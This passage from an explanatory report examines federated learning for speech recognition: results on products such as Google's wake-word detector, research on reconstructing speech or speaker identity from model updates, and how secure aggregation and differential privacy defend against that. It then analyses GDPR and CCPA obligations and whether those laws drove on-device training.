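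| Audiobooks | Telephone calls | 19.82% | 21.45% | 10.06% |
| Common Voice | Telephone calls | 42.56% | 27.43% | 10.53% |

For audiobooks the remaining gap is under two points, but for telephone calls the lack of transcripts more than doubles the error rate. If an assistant's maker has transcribed speech from customers who opted in, it will resemble the speech on other customers' devices, so the audiobook results are a better guide. The telephone results are a better guide when the transcribed speech comes from paid speakers reading aloud in a studio. For mismatched speech, Bae and colleagues recommend the global teacher as safer because it is less sensitive to the training settings.

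The researchers simulated all of this with public English recordings. No simulated phones lost their connection or left mid-round, and they did not test the method with differential privacy. The researchers warn that the two may conflict, because their method needs stable training steps and differential privacy adds noise.

### Which speech products learn this way

The best-documented case is the "Hey Google" detector. In March 2021, *Google Assistant is Learning to Limit Accidental Activation on Android* reported that a few Google Pixel owners had received a setting that let their phones save audio for federated learning. The setting was off by default, according to 9to5Google's *Google Assistant using federated learning on Android to improve ‘Hey Google’ accuracy*. The 2022 study by Hard and colleagues describes the resulting detector as the first speech model trained with federated learning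 and released to users.

Even with this setting on, a user's audio can leave the phone. Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve* explains that when Assistant activates, even by mistake, it may also send the recording to Google's servers to answer the request. Google keeps that copy if the user has separately agreed to save audio recordings. A recording of a single command can therefore be stored both temporarily on the phone for federated learning and in the user's history on Google's servers.

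Google also uses federated learning for dictation in Gboard, its phone keyboard. Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better* describes a setting called "Improve for everyone", which saves recordings and transcripts on the device to improve voice and typing recognition. Google may also separately ask users to donate audio, which it stores on its servers and uses for conventional training, so federated learning has not replaced the collection of recordings in Gboard. Google says it may still learn from the data on a device through federated learning if the user declines to donate.

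The evidence is less clear for particular recognisers. Google says on a help page that it trains its speech models on users' devices and combines what they learn, but this doesn't establish which products' models have improved as a result. Xiao and colleagues trained their recogniser on real phones but do not report releasing it to users. Hard and colleagues list speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to a device's owner, among the existing commercial uses of federated learning.

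Apple's two studies of speech recognisers are simulations, so they don't show that Siri learns to transcribe speech through federated learning. Bae and colleagues state that their settings do not represent any system Apple has deployed or plans to deploy.

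## Protecting model updates: attacks, secure aggregation and differential privacy

In federated learning, the recordings stay on the phone, but the phone sends the server a model update calculated from them. If a phone trains on "remind me to take my insulin at eight", its update makes "insulin" more probable after "take my" and other words less probable. Someone who sees the update can work backwards from these changes to infer what the user said.

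*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that an attacker can recover training images and text from model updates alone. Many engineers had assumed that updates were safe to share. Other researchers have since adapted such attacks to speech.

### What speech updates reveal

Li, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning*, reconstructed audio from the updates of a small model that detects ten spoken commands, such as "stop" and "go". Each update came from one training step on a single one-second clip. When the model used mel spectrograms, a common representation of sound, a speaker-verification system accepted 90.5% of 400 rebuilt clips as the same person as in the original. With MFCC, another common representation, small errors spoiled the rebuilt audio and only 2.5% passed.

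Full recognisers process longer speech, which is harder to reconstruct. *A Method to Reveal Speaker Identity in Distributed ASR Training* (Dang, Thakkar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an attacker could use model updates to identify which of 2,484 audiobook readers had spoken a clip of one to four seconds. The attack identified the right reader for 34% of 600 clips. The speaker-identification model it used was right for only 42% when given the original audio, so the updates retained most of the information that model could use. But the conditions favoured the attacker, who knew each clip's transcript and length, had other recordings of every reader, and targeted an untrained recogniser.

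An attacker can also recover the words. In *Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training* (2021), the same researchers attacked a recogniser that outputs pieces of words. They recovered the exact set of word pieces for 98.8% of 402 short clips, and for 93.3% after the recogniser had trained for 10,000 steps. They reconstructed the whole transcript exactly, with the pieces in order, for 97.5% of clips early in training but only about 40% later. Even out of order, the pieces of the insulin command would reveal sensitive information.

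An update can even work like a voiceprint. In *Privacy attacks for automatic speech recognition acoustic models*, Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2021) adapted each copy of a recogniser to about four minutes of one person's TED talk, then tested whether an attacker could tell that two copies came from the same speaker. Their two best attacks used no recordings of the speaker and had equal error rates of about 1% and 2%. So a server that removed account numbers from updates might still be able to link one user's updates across rounds.

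The 1% result may partly reflect an unusual design, because this recogniser received a numerical description of the speaker as an extra input. *Federated Learning for ASR based on Wav2vec 2.0* (Nguyen, Mdhaffar and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack on a recogniser without that input, giving the attacker about five minutes of the target's speech. The equal error rate was 5% to 20% in the layers that revealed the most, and the attack became harder in later rounds.

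Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025), in *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, tested what an attacker could learn about an unknown person from an update based on one utterance. These are the attack's accuracies on three recognisers, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Attribute | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native or non-native accent | 100% | 80% | 93% |
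| Aged 18–24 or 35–44 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Dysarthria or not | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Calm or angry | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Male or female | 64% | 63% | 46% |

The samples were small, with only 15 speakers in the dysarthria test. The results probably differ because a recogniser has to change more to fit speech that is new to it. When the researchers first trained Wav2Vec2 on 137 clips in ten accents, the attack's accuracy on those accents fell from at least 90% to at most 20%. Five accents left out of this training remained easy to identify. People with unfamiliar accents, who have the most to gain from on-device training, may also reveal the most by taking part.

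### Whether averaging hides the clips

A phone can train on several clips before it sends anything. The two studies by Dang and colleagues tested how much this helps:

| Training before the phone sends its update | Speaker identified | Exact set of word pieces recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One clip | 40% | 98.8% |
| Two clips, averaged | 37% | Not tested |
| Four clips, averaged | 19% | 100% |
| Eight clips, averaged | 5% | 100% |
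| Eight training steps, one clip per step | 24.5% | 16% |

The speaker results are for clips of one to two seconds, so the first figure is higher than the overall 34%. In the last row, the speaker test used the same clip at every step, while the word test used different clips.

Averaging clips protected the speaker's voice much better than the words. The number of clips can be small in practice. When Xiao and colleagues trained a recogniser on real phones, each phone used only two per round. But their recogniser was already well trained, so the speaker attack might have worked less well on it.

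Large batches aren't a safe defence on their own either. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 just by observing an update. Unlike these images, recordings vary in length, so the result may not carry over to speech.

Some simple changes to training make particular attacks much less successful. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, cut speaker identification from 34% to below 1%, and at some settings it also made the recogniser more accurate. In the word-piece study, sending only whether each parameter should go up or down cut exact recovery from 98.8% to 10.4%. Neither method guarantees protection, since somebody could design a new attack around it.

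All these speech attacks assume that the server runs training normally and only studies the updates. *TIGER* (2026) notes that a malicious server can extract much more by altering the model it sends out, though phones may detect this if they can check the model.

### How secure aggregation works

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of many updates without access to any individual update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) proposed using random masks that cancel out in the sum.

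Suppose phone A's update to a parameter is +0.10 and phone B's is −0.04. The phones write these in hundredths, as 10 and −4, and use arithmetic that wraps round at 1,000, so that −4 becomes 996. They then agree on a random number between 0 and 999 that the server doesn't know, such as 637. Phone A adds it and phone B subtracts it:

| | Update | Mask | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone A | 10 | +637 | 647 |
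| Phone B | 996 | −637 | 359 |
| Sum, wrapped at 1,000 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server learns that the updates add up to +0.06. Since every mask was equally likely, 647 tells it nothing about phone A's update.

With more phones, each pair shares its own set of masks, one for each of the recogniser's millions of parameters. The pair only has to agree on a short random seed, from which both phones generate the same masks.

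If a phone loses its connection partway through, its masks no longer cancel. Each phone therefore gives the others shares of its secrets in advance, and the server can use these shares to remove the leftover masks. A second, private mask protects a phone whose update arrives late. The other phones will help remove either the shared masks or the private one, but never both, so the server can't unmask an update by pretending the phone dropped out. In the 2016 design, the sum always covers more than half of the phones that started.

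The number of pairs grows quickly, from 79,800 in a round of 400 phones to about 20 billion in a round of 200,000. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version in which each phone shares masks with a limited number of others, so the server's work grows much more slowly.

Secure aggregation still reveals the sum of the updates. In the example, phone A can subtract its own update, 10, from the sum, 6, to learn phone B's update. A server that controlled every phone but one could learn the remaining phone's update in the same way. Even the sum from a large round with only honest participants can reveal information about one user. If only one user in the round says a rare surname, most of the change that makes this surname more probable comes from that user. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (2024) studies how a server can infer the labels in the training data from the sum alone. The finished model may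 also have memorised some clips, whether or not the phones used secure aggregation. For reasons like these, *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) recommends adding noise as well.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what training produces. Suppose dataset D includes all the clips of the user who asks for insulin reminders, and dataset D′ is the same except that it has none of them. Training involves chance, so either dataset could lead to many different models. For any set of possible models R, the guarantee is:

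Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ

M is the training process, and the inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. For example, R could be the set of models that fill the gap in "remind Mister ... to take his insulin" with this user's surname.

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely the user's clips can make such a result. The result can become at most about 11% more likely if ε is 0.1, and about 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1. The parameter δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, roughly the chance that this limit fails. Pelikan and colleagues set it at 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Researchers write the two together as (ε, δ), for example (7.2, 10⁻⁹).

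This is user-level privacy, because D and D′ differ by everything one user contributed. A weaker version covers only individual clips, which would do little to protect someone who asks for the same reminder every evening.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

A company can achieve this guarantee in three steps:

1. Each phone clips its update Δ, shrinking it if its length |Δ| exceeds a limit C. The result is Δ × min(1, C / |Δ|). With a limit of 0.5, for example, the update (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, becomes (0.3, 0.4).
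2. The phones or the server add random noise, so that each parameter in the sum of the updates receives noise with a standard deviation of z × C. A larger z gives more privacy.
3. The company calculates the total ε over all rounds, since each round can reveal a little more. The calculation takes into account z, the number of rounds and the chance that any given user takes part in a round.

Clipping ensures that no user can change the sum by more than C, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect.

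If the server adds the noise, users have to trust it with their unprotected updates. In Pelikan and colleagues' design, each phone instead adds a small share of the noise before sending its update. But in a round of 204,800 phones, each share is only about 1/450 of the total, so one update has little protection by itself and the phones still need secure aggregation.

### Why more users make the noise less harmful

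The server divides the noisy sum by the number of phones, so the noise in the average shrinks as more phones take part. Suppose C and z are both 1, and the average update raises a parameter by 0.001. In a round of 1,000 phones, the noise in the average is about 0.001, as large as the change. In a round of 200,000 phones, it is 0.000005, or 200 times smaller than the change.

A company can use the extra users to get a better guarantee for the same loss of accuracy. Pelikan and colleagues kept the noise in the average at three millionths of the clipping limit and calculated ε for different numbers of users:

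| Phones per round | Users in total | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 34,753 | 120 million |
| 102,400 | 3.5 million | 370 |
| 204,800 | 7 million | 42 |
| 204,800 | 70 million | 7.2 |
| 204,800 | 695 million | 3.7 |

The total number of users matters even when the rounds are the same size. With 7 million users, each takes part in about 59 rounds on average, but with 70 million, each takes part in only about six.

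### Why large recognisers need a limit for each layer

Every parameter receives noise, so the total noise grows with the size of the model. For 250 million parameters, the total noise is about 15,800 times (the square root of 250 million) as long as the noise in one parameter. At the z of about 0.61 used for the 7.2 guarantee, with only 1,024 phones per round, the total noise would be more than nine times the maximum length that clipping allows for the average update. With 204,800 phones, it would be about a twentieth of that maximum.

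The noise is also equally strong in every layer, but the size of the updates varies. In Pelikan and colleagues' recogniser, updates to the attention parameters, which relate different moments of the audio, were about a tenth as large as updates to the parameters that keep values within a workable range. Clipping the whole update at once shrinks both by the same factor and can leave the attention updates too small to distinguish from the noise.

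Per-layer clipping gives each layer its own limit, chosen so that:

C₁² + C₂² + ... + C_H² = C²

H is the number of layers. The whole update still can't be longer than C, so the privacy guarantee doesn't change. Suppose C is 1 and two layers have updates of length 10 and 1. A single limit on the whole update shrinks them to about 0.995 and 0.0995. Separate limits of 0.71 shrink both to 0.71, so the smaller update is about seven times as large relative to the same noise. This distorts the balance between layers, but the server partly corrects it by scaling each layer's step to the size of its parameters.

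The word error rate was 19.1% without noise. With noise at three millionths of the limit, it was 31.1% using a single limit and 20.4% using limits based on the size of each layer.

### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Pelikan and colleagues' figures give these costs for recognising English recordings from Common Voice, compared with federated training without noise:

| Users in total | Phones per round | Guarantee | WER | Cost in points |
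|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 204,800 | (7.2, 10⁻⁹) | 20.4% | 1.3 |
| 7 million | 204,800 | (4.5, 10⁻⁹) | 23.7% | 4.6 |
| 1.7 million | 51,200 | (6.5, 10⁻⁹) | 28.2% | 9.1 |

Central training reached 17.8%, so even the most accurate of these options is 2.6 points behind it. The method needs at least several million users, which rules out most companies and makes it harder to train recognisers for languages with few speakers.

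These results are extrapolations. The researchers trained with 1,024 simulated phones per round, where ε was in the millions and the privacy guarantee was meaningless. They assumed that larger rounds with the same noise in the average would give the same WER. This is plausible, since larger rounds improved accuracy in their experiments without noise, but they didn't test it.

A company would also need enough available phones. One round with 204,800 phones would take about two-thirds of the phones Google could use in a day when it trained its wake-word detector. Pelikan and colleagues consider rounds of this size realistic because earlier deployments of federated learning have used 150,000 phones at a time.

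### How much protection an ε of 7.2 gives

Pelikan and colleagues regard an ε below 10 as useful in practice. But at an ε of 7.2, one user's clips could make some result up to about 1,340 times as likely (e^7.2). At an ε of 4.5, the factor is about 90.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a company trained on a certain person's recordings. Ignoring δ, these are the highest probabilities the attacker could reach after studying the model:

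| ε | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 4.5 | 8% |
| 7.2 | 57% |

Researchers disagree about how much such a loose limit protects people in practice. *Stolen Memories* (2019) attacked models trained with various values of ε and concluded that the practical benefits of large values "cannot be taken for granted". *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) argues that large values often protect people, because the formal guarantee assumes an attacker who knows everything in the dataset except whether it includes the target. A real attacker is also uncertain about the other data, which makes the target's presence harder to detect.

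The speaker-identification study gives the second view some support. Adding noise reduced the attack's success from 34% to 0.5%, even though the noise was so weak that the formal guarantee was almost meaningless. But the experiment tested only one attack, and the noise raised the WER from 10.5% to 19.6%.

The disagreement is largely about which attacker a company should prepare for. The formal limit covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but at 7.2 it still allows a serious leak. A company that relies on such a value should also attack its own model, for example with the masking test.

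### Speech language models and untranscribed speech

Some newer recognisers join an audio encoder, which analyses the sound, to a large language model, which writes the text. Luque, López and Sant (2026), in *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs*, found that per-layer clipping can fail badly on these models. They simulated federated training on audiobooks in eight languages, with 316 speakers as the users. In one model, the typical update differed about twelvefold in size between the encoder and the language model. In another, Voxtral, the difference was only 1.7-fold:

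| Clipping method | WER, twelvefold difference | WER, 1.7-fold difference |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | 18.4% | 13.6% |
| One limit for the whole update | 19.6% | 14.7% |
| Limits based on layer size | 30.5% | Not tested |
| Limits that adapt to the size of recent updates | 26.0% | 14.1% |
| Separate budgets for the encoder and the language model | 19.9% | 15.0% |

When limits were based on layer size, the encoder's many parameters took up most of the total limit and left too little for the language model. Separate budgets fixed this in the first model but performed worst of the private methods in Voxtral. A company therefore can't simply reuse Pelikan and colleagues' settings on a different kind of recogniser.

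A single limit did slightly better than separate budgets in both models. Luque and colleagues still see an advantage in separate budgets when the difference is large, because the encoder, which handles the speaker's voice, gets about 4.5 times as much noise relative to its limit. The guarantee for the whole update stays the same.

The paper doesn't give a value for ε, and it was probably very high. Pelikan and colleagues calculated an ε of 270 even with twice as much noise relative to the limit and each user taking part in about six rounds instead of 12.

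Both studies gave the simulated devices correct transcripts, so the 1.3-point degradation doesn't include the errors that pseudo-labels add. Bae and colleagues used pseudo-labels but left combining them with privacy noise to future work.

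## Whether on-device training meets the law, and whether the law caused it

In Europe, federated learning doesn't satisfy privacy law merely by keeping recordings on the phone, because the company still needs consent and keeps most of its other duties. Whether it satisfies the law in California depends on whether a company "collects" speech that it never receives. The dates and the companies' stated motives give only limited support to the common claim that GDPR and the CCPA led to on-device training.

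### Who is responsible for training on a phone

Suppose the user in Germany says "remind me to take my insulin at eight" to a phone. The phone keeps the clip, trains a model on it overnight and sends the company a model update. GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, including storing and using it. Training on the clip is therefore processing, even though the user owns the phone.

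The company is the controller even if it never sees the recordings, because it chose the model, which clips to keep and what information to send back, all to improve its own product. In *Jehovan todistajat* (July 2018), the Court of Justice held that a religious community could be a joint controller of notes its members took while preaching door to door, even if it had no access to them. A company that trains a model on users' phones decides far more about the processing than that community did.

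A feature that adapts to the device owner's voice and sends nothing back is a harder case. Its maker could argue that it only supplies a tool, like the maker of a word processor, and is not the controller of the data people process with it. That argument fails for federated learning, which exists to improve a model for everyone.

*Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), by the European regulators EDPS and AEPD, also concludes that decentralised training does not exempt a provider from data protection law. Processing on each device still needs a legal ground, transparency, data minimisation and security.

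### Whether the phone needs consent to take part

The EDPB wrote in a footnote to its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants that it would have to reassess how the device-access rule applies if assistants began to work locally. It has not published that reassessment, but its *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023) answer most of the question. The EDPB adopted the final version in October 2024 with minimal changes, according to the legal commentary *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (Mondaq, 2023, later updated).

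The rule applies to both storage and access. In the EDPB's reading, information counts as stored even if it stays in working memory only briefly, and even if the device's own sensors or programs produced it. Applied to federated learning, this gives:

1. The server sends the phone a model and instructions for training. The phone stores them, so the rule applies.
2. The company's software saves clips for training. The EDPB treats storage that a company brings about through software as the company's own, so the rule probably applies here too.
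3. The phone trains on the clips. An app may use information from the microphone or from local files without triggering the rule, as long as the information stays on the device.
4. The phone sends its update. The EDPB considers it access when a device sends the result of local processing back over the network, and producing the result locally makes no difference.

The last step alone brings federated learning under the rule. The guidelines don't deal with the exceptions, but training fits neither of them, wherever it happens. The company therefore needs the user's consent, just as it would to upload the recording for training.

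Secure aggregation and differential privacy don't change this result, because the device-access rule isn't limited to personal data.

The EDPB also discusses malicious software that uses a device's processor for somebody else's benefit, such as mining cryptocurrency. In its view, the rule applies as soon as someone distributes such software over a network, even if the software sends nothing back until later. Federated learning also uses the phone's processor for the company's benefit, though it is not malicious. By this reasoning, the company needs consent before training starts, not just before the phone sends its update.

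Mondaq objects that if working memory counts as storage, then almost everything in a browser or app is "stored", including an ordinary banner advertisement. It adds that the EDPB may be exceeding its authority, because in some countries the privacy regulator doesn't enforce this rule. These are reasonable objections to the guidelines, but they wouldn't do much to help Google defend its wake-word training, because phones kept the audio clips for up to 63 days.

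A company using secure aggregation has a better argument. Each phone sends the server only masked numbers, which are meaningless alone, so the company arguably gains access to nothing on any particular phone. But the company designed the masks to cancel out so that it could obtain the sum of what the phones had learned. No court appears to have ruled on this.

### Whether model updates are personal data

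Consent under the device-access rule doesn't depend on whether updates are personal data, but the company's GDPR duties on its own servers do. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the SRB, the EU body that handles failing banks, invited comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data.

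The Court made three findings that matter here, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025):

- A personal opinion relates to its author, so a regulator need not analyse its content, purpose and effects to establish the link.
- Coded data are not personal data for everyone in all cases, because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone.
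- The duty to inform people depends on whether the controller could identify them when it collected the data, not on whether a later recipient can.

Unlike an opinion, a model update needs evidence to link it to the user. Attacks on updates to speech models have provided some by recovering words and revealing accents. Those attacks worked best on updates from a single clip or an untrained model, so the result could differ for a particular product.

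The company also has to consider whether it could identify the user. It is rarely in Deloitte's position, because its server usually receives the phone's internet address, and it may have an account and other recordings from the same person. Removing the account number from an update is probably not enough. If secure aggregation gives the company only the sum of thousands of updates, it has a much better case that it holds no personal data, provided that no one user's contribution stands out.

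The finding on notice applies even if the sum is perfectly anonymous. The clip was personal data on the phone, so the company must tell the user before training on it. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but that law defines personal data as GDPR does.

EDPS and AEPD advise companies to test, when they design the system, whether anyone could extract information about a person from the updates. They acknowledge that reconstruction is complicated and works for only a fraction of the training data, but they reject any assumption that updates are anonymous. The UK government's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2024) gives more specific advice. It recommends considering attackers who see one device's update, who watch the model change over time, or who manipulate it. Secure aggregation doesn't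 stop attackers from watching the model, so the company must assess that risk separately.

For a company using federated learning, the likely position in Europe is:

| What the server can see | Personal data on the server? | Consent to use the device |
|---|---|---|
| Each update, with an account or internet address | Yes, unless tests show that updates reveal nothing about users | Needed |
| Each update, without these identifiers | Probably, because the update may identify the speaker | Needed |
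| Only the sum of many updates | Possibly not, if no user's contribution stands out | Needed |
| Only the sum, with strong differential privacy | Probably not | Needed |

The clips on the phone are personal data in all four cases.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are still a draft, which was open for comment until 30 October. Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that under the draft, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. She warns that keeping a genetic dataset away from someone's relatives doesn't stop others from using the relatives' DNA to identify that person. Voices carry a similar risk. Even if a company shows its updates to nobody who knows the speaker, an attacker could still compare them with an online video of the speaker.

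The European Commission tried to settle the question in companies' favour with its Digital Omnibus proposal, which would have made clear that data are not necessarily personal just because somebody could use them to identify an individual. White reports that the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The national governments rejected the change and proposed standards for coded data instead.

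### Which duties remain and which become easier

The insulin command is health data wherever the training happens, so the user's consent must still be explicit. Training on a phone instead of a server therefore makes little difference to the legal basis.

If the user withdraws consent, the phone can stop training and delete its clips immediately. But the earlier updates are already part of the shared model, and with secure aggregation the company can't identify the user's contribution. GDPR's separate right to object applies to training based on legitimate interests, not consent.

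The company must still explain the training, and the EDPS and AEPD want it to tell people that someone might reconstruct data from the updates or the model. The company will very likely still need an impact assessment, although local training makes it easier to show that the use of sensitive data is proportionate. None of this solves the problem of guests, whose voices may be in the clips on the user's phone.

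On-device training makes several duties easier to meet. The company has no central archive of recordings that could be stolen or reused for another purpose. No reviewer can listen to the clips, and users who want them deleted don't have to rely on the company to find every copy. Data minimisation improves only partly. The EDPS and AEPD point out that federated learning reduces the amount of data the company receives but not the amount used for training. Phones may even store more data, as Google's did when they saved near-activations.

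On-device training is harder to check because the company can't compare clips from different phones. It may not notice that it has too few speakers with a particular accent. EDPS and AEPD suggest that the server could collect statistics about the data on each device. But if a phone sends its owner's accent to the server, more information leaves the device, so the user's consent has to cover that too.

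On-device training also shifts some responsibility for security to people who lack the skills for it. EDPS and AEPD warn that attackers could feed false examples to some devices, such as clips of "insulin" transcribed as "insulation", and spoil the model for everyone. Companies usually defend against this by looking for abnormal updates. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so a company that uses it needs other ways to detect or limit such attacks.

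### Whether California counts local training as collection

Most of the CCPA's duties start when a business collects personal information. Section 1798.140 defines collecting as "buying, renting, gathering, obtaining, receiving, or accessing any personal information" about a consumer by any means, including by observing the consumer's behaviour.

A company can say that it does none of these things to a clip that stays on the phone. A court dismissed the Illinois biometric claim against Samsung on this kind of argument, although under a different law and because of what those plaintiffs had failed to allege. The user can point to the word "accessing", since the company's software opens the clip and trains on it for the company. That is arguably access by the company even if no employee or server ever has the audio.

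The second reading seems better for federated learning, since the company gets something useful from the clip. A feature that only personalises the phone for its owner is more likely to fall outside the definition. The risk assessment regulations slightly support this distinction, because they list federated learning among the safeguards a company may consider. A safeguard would be unnecessary if federated learning took all training outside the law. But organisations such as hospitals also use federated learning to train on data they have already collected, so the regulators may have had those systems in mind.

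If the company can reasonably link the update to a person or household, it has received personal information. The CCPA excludes aggregate information about a group if nobody can reasonably single out a consumer from it, so the law may not cover a sum of many updates.

The answer matters less in practice in California than in Europe, because California usually doesn't require consent for a company's own training. If local training does count as collection, the company must describe it in its notice, state how long the phone keeps the clips, and respond to deletion requests. A company can easily meet these duties with a clear setting and automatic deletion, so it has little reason to rely on an untested definition.

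### Whether the laws came before the technology

If privacy law caused on-device training, the law should have come first, or at least companies should have seen it coming. These are the main dates:

| Date | Privacy law | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | The European Commission proposes GDPR | |
| February 2016 | | Google researchers publish federated learning |
| April 2016 | The EU adopts GDPR | |
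| April 2017 | | Google announces that it is testing federated learning in its Gboard keyboard |
| May 2018 | GDPR starts to apply | |
| June 2018 | California enacts the CCPA | |
| March 2019 | | Google puts on-device recognition in the Pixel keyboard |
| January 2020 | The CCPA takes effect | |
| March 2021 | | Some Pixel owners receive the setting for training "Hey Google" on their phones |

The CCPA can't have caused the invention of federated learning, because California enacted it more than two years after Google's paper on the method, and after the first tests in Gboard. GDPR is harder to rule out as a cause. The paper appeared two months before the EU adopted the law, but the proposal had been public for four years, and a company of Google's size would have been tracking it.

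McMahan and colleagues describe their invention as an application of data minimisation as set out in a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy, and do not connect it to European law. The report asked Congress to pass a privacy law, but Congress did not. Ideas about privacy regulation therefore influenced the inventors even without a binding law. But GDPR and American policy drew on the same older principles, so the citation is not enough to separate their effects.

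For speech, the order of events fits the claim better. Google's "Hey Google" setting arrived almost three years after GDPR took effect and was off by default, as the device-access rule would require. But the technology needed those years to develop, and after the 2019 leak Google had promised to ask users before storing audio. The opt-in setting could reflect legal advice, concern about bad publicity, or both.

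### The reasons companies and researchers give

Apple's researchers present privacy as a commitment, not a legal requirement. Bae and colleagues open their paper by calling privacy "foundational" to building machine learning systems, then justify using real speech on the practical ground that synthetic speech does not yet replace it. Pelikan and colleagues introduce their work as a way to protect users more strongly than federated learning alone. Neither introduction mentions GDPR or the CCPA.

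This silence is weak evidence against legal influence. Engineers write speech papers to persuade other engineers that a method works, and a company's lawyers would have little reason to want their advice included. Public statements are also weak evidence of a company's motives, since it gains more from saying that it cares about privacy than from saying that a regulator left it no choice.

Regulators more readily link federated learning to data protection law. The AEPD's *The Agency and the European Supervisor analyse the benefits and challenges* (2025) calls the technique strategic for organisations trying to balance innovation with data protection compliance. This is good evidence that regulators now encourage it, but it can't explain decisions Google made years earlier. A privacy regulator also has an interest in showing that its rules lead to better technology.

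Companies would have several reasons to process speech on devices even without GDPR or CCPA. Speed and unreliable connections explain on-device recognition well, and Amazon and Google both advertised faster responses. They don't explain on-device training, because training a model on a phone overnight doesn't give the user faster answers. Local Siri processing therefore doesn't prove that privacy law led to federated learning, since on-device recognition and federated learning serve different purposes.

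It is doubtful that companies train speech recognition on phones to save money on servers. Phones supply free processing power, but EDPS and AEPD note that communication can be less efficient when many personal devices exchange a large model. Google also kept training on its own servers while it trained on phones. A company that only wanted to reduce its costs could train on fewer recordings.

A more convincing motive for on-device training is access to speech that a company could not otherwise get. When a phone should wake but doesn't, the audio is never sent to a server, but the phone can save it and use it for training. Privacy law is part of the reason companies can't collect this audio on their servers, since uploading it without consent would be unlawful in Europe. But even if it were legal, few customers would accept a phone that uploaded what they said when it had not woken.

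Reputation probably mattered as well. Google stopped its human reviews in 2019 after a leak, and Apple suspended its own after press reports. GDPR had by then applied for more than a year without stopping the reviews. The timing is evidence that companies can respond faster to publicity than to the law alone, although publicity also led Hamburg's regulator to intervene. Those decisions concerned who could listen to recordings, so they don't show why the companies developed on-device training.

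### How strong the legal pressure appears to be

If the laws pushed companies firmly towards on-device training, it should be common by now, but few companies have documented using it in speech products. The clearest example is a wake-word detector, not a full recogniser. Companies may use it elsewhere without publishing details. Engineering difficulty may also explain the shortage, since Pelikan and colleagues attribute the lack of earlier work on private federated speech recognition to the difficulty of training large models. The small number of deployments therefore shows that the laws have not forced companies to adopt the technique, though they may still have influenced them.

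Bae and colleagues used only public recordings, but that does not show that the law had no influence on their research. Privacy rules may be one reason to choose public data, which also lets other researchers repeat the experiment.

Amazon's decision in 2025 to end local transcription on Echo speakers is stronger evidence that legal pressure has limits. Both laws were in force, and Amazon still moved those customers' audio back to its servers. It had offered the local option only in the United States. A company responding mainly to GDPR would have had more reason to offer it in Germany, though Amazon may have started with English because its local model was ready in that language first. The option covered recognition rather than training, so its removal is only weak evidence of where Amazon trains its models.

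The legal analysis is another reason to doubt that the law strongly encouraged on-device training. If a company needs consent whether it trains on a phone or a server, the main advantages of the phone under GDPR are lower risks and an easier impact assessment. These are smaller advantages than an exemption from consent would be. The incentive may have been stronger in 2016 or 2021 if companies believed that model updates were anonymous and needed no consent.

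The evidence best supports a modest causal claim. Concern about privacy shaped federated learning from the beginning, and GDPR probably made it more attractive for speech, but neither GDPR nor CCPA was necessary for its invention, and neither has made it standard. Comparing countries would be a better test. If a company introduced on-device training first, or only, where the law was strict, and had equally good models for other places, the law would be the most likely explanation. The impact assessments that GDPR requires might also record why a company chose to train on phones, but companies don't have to publish them.
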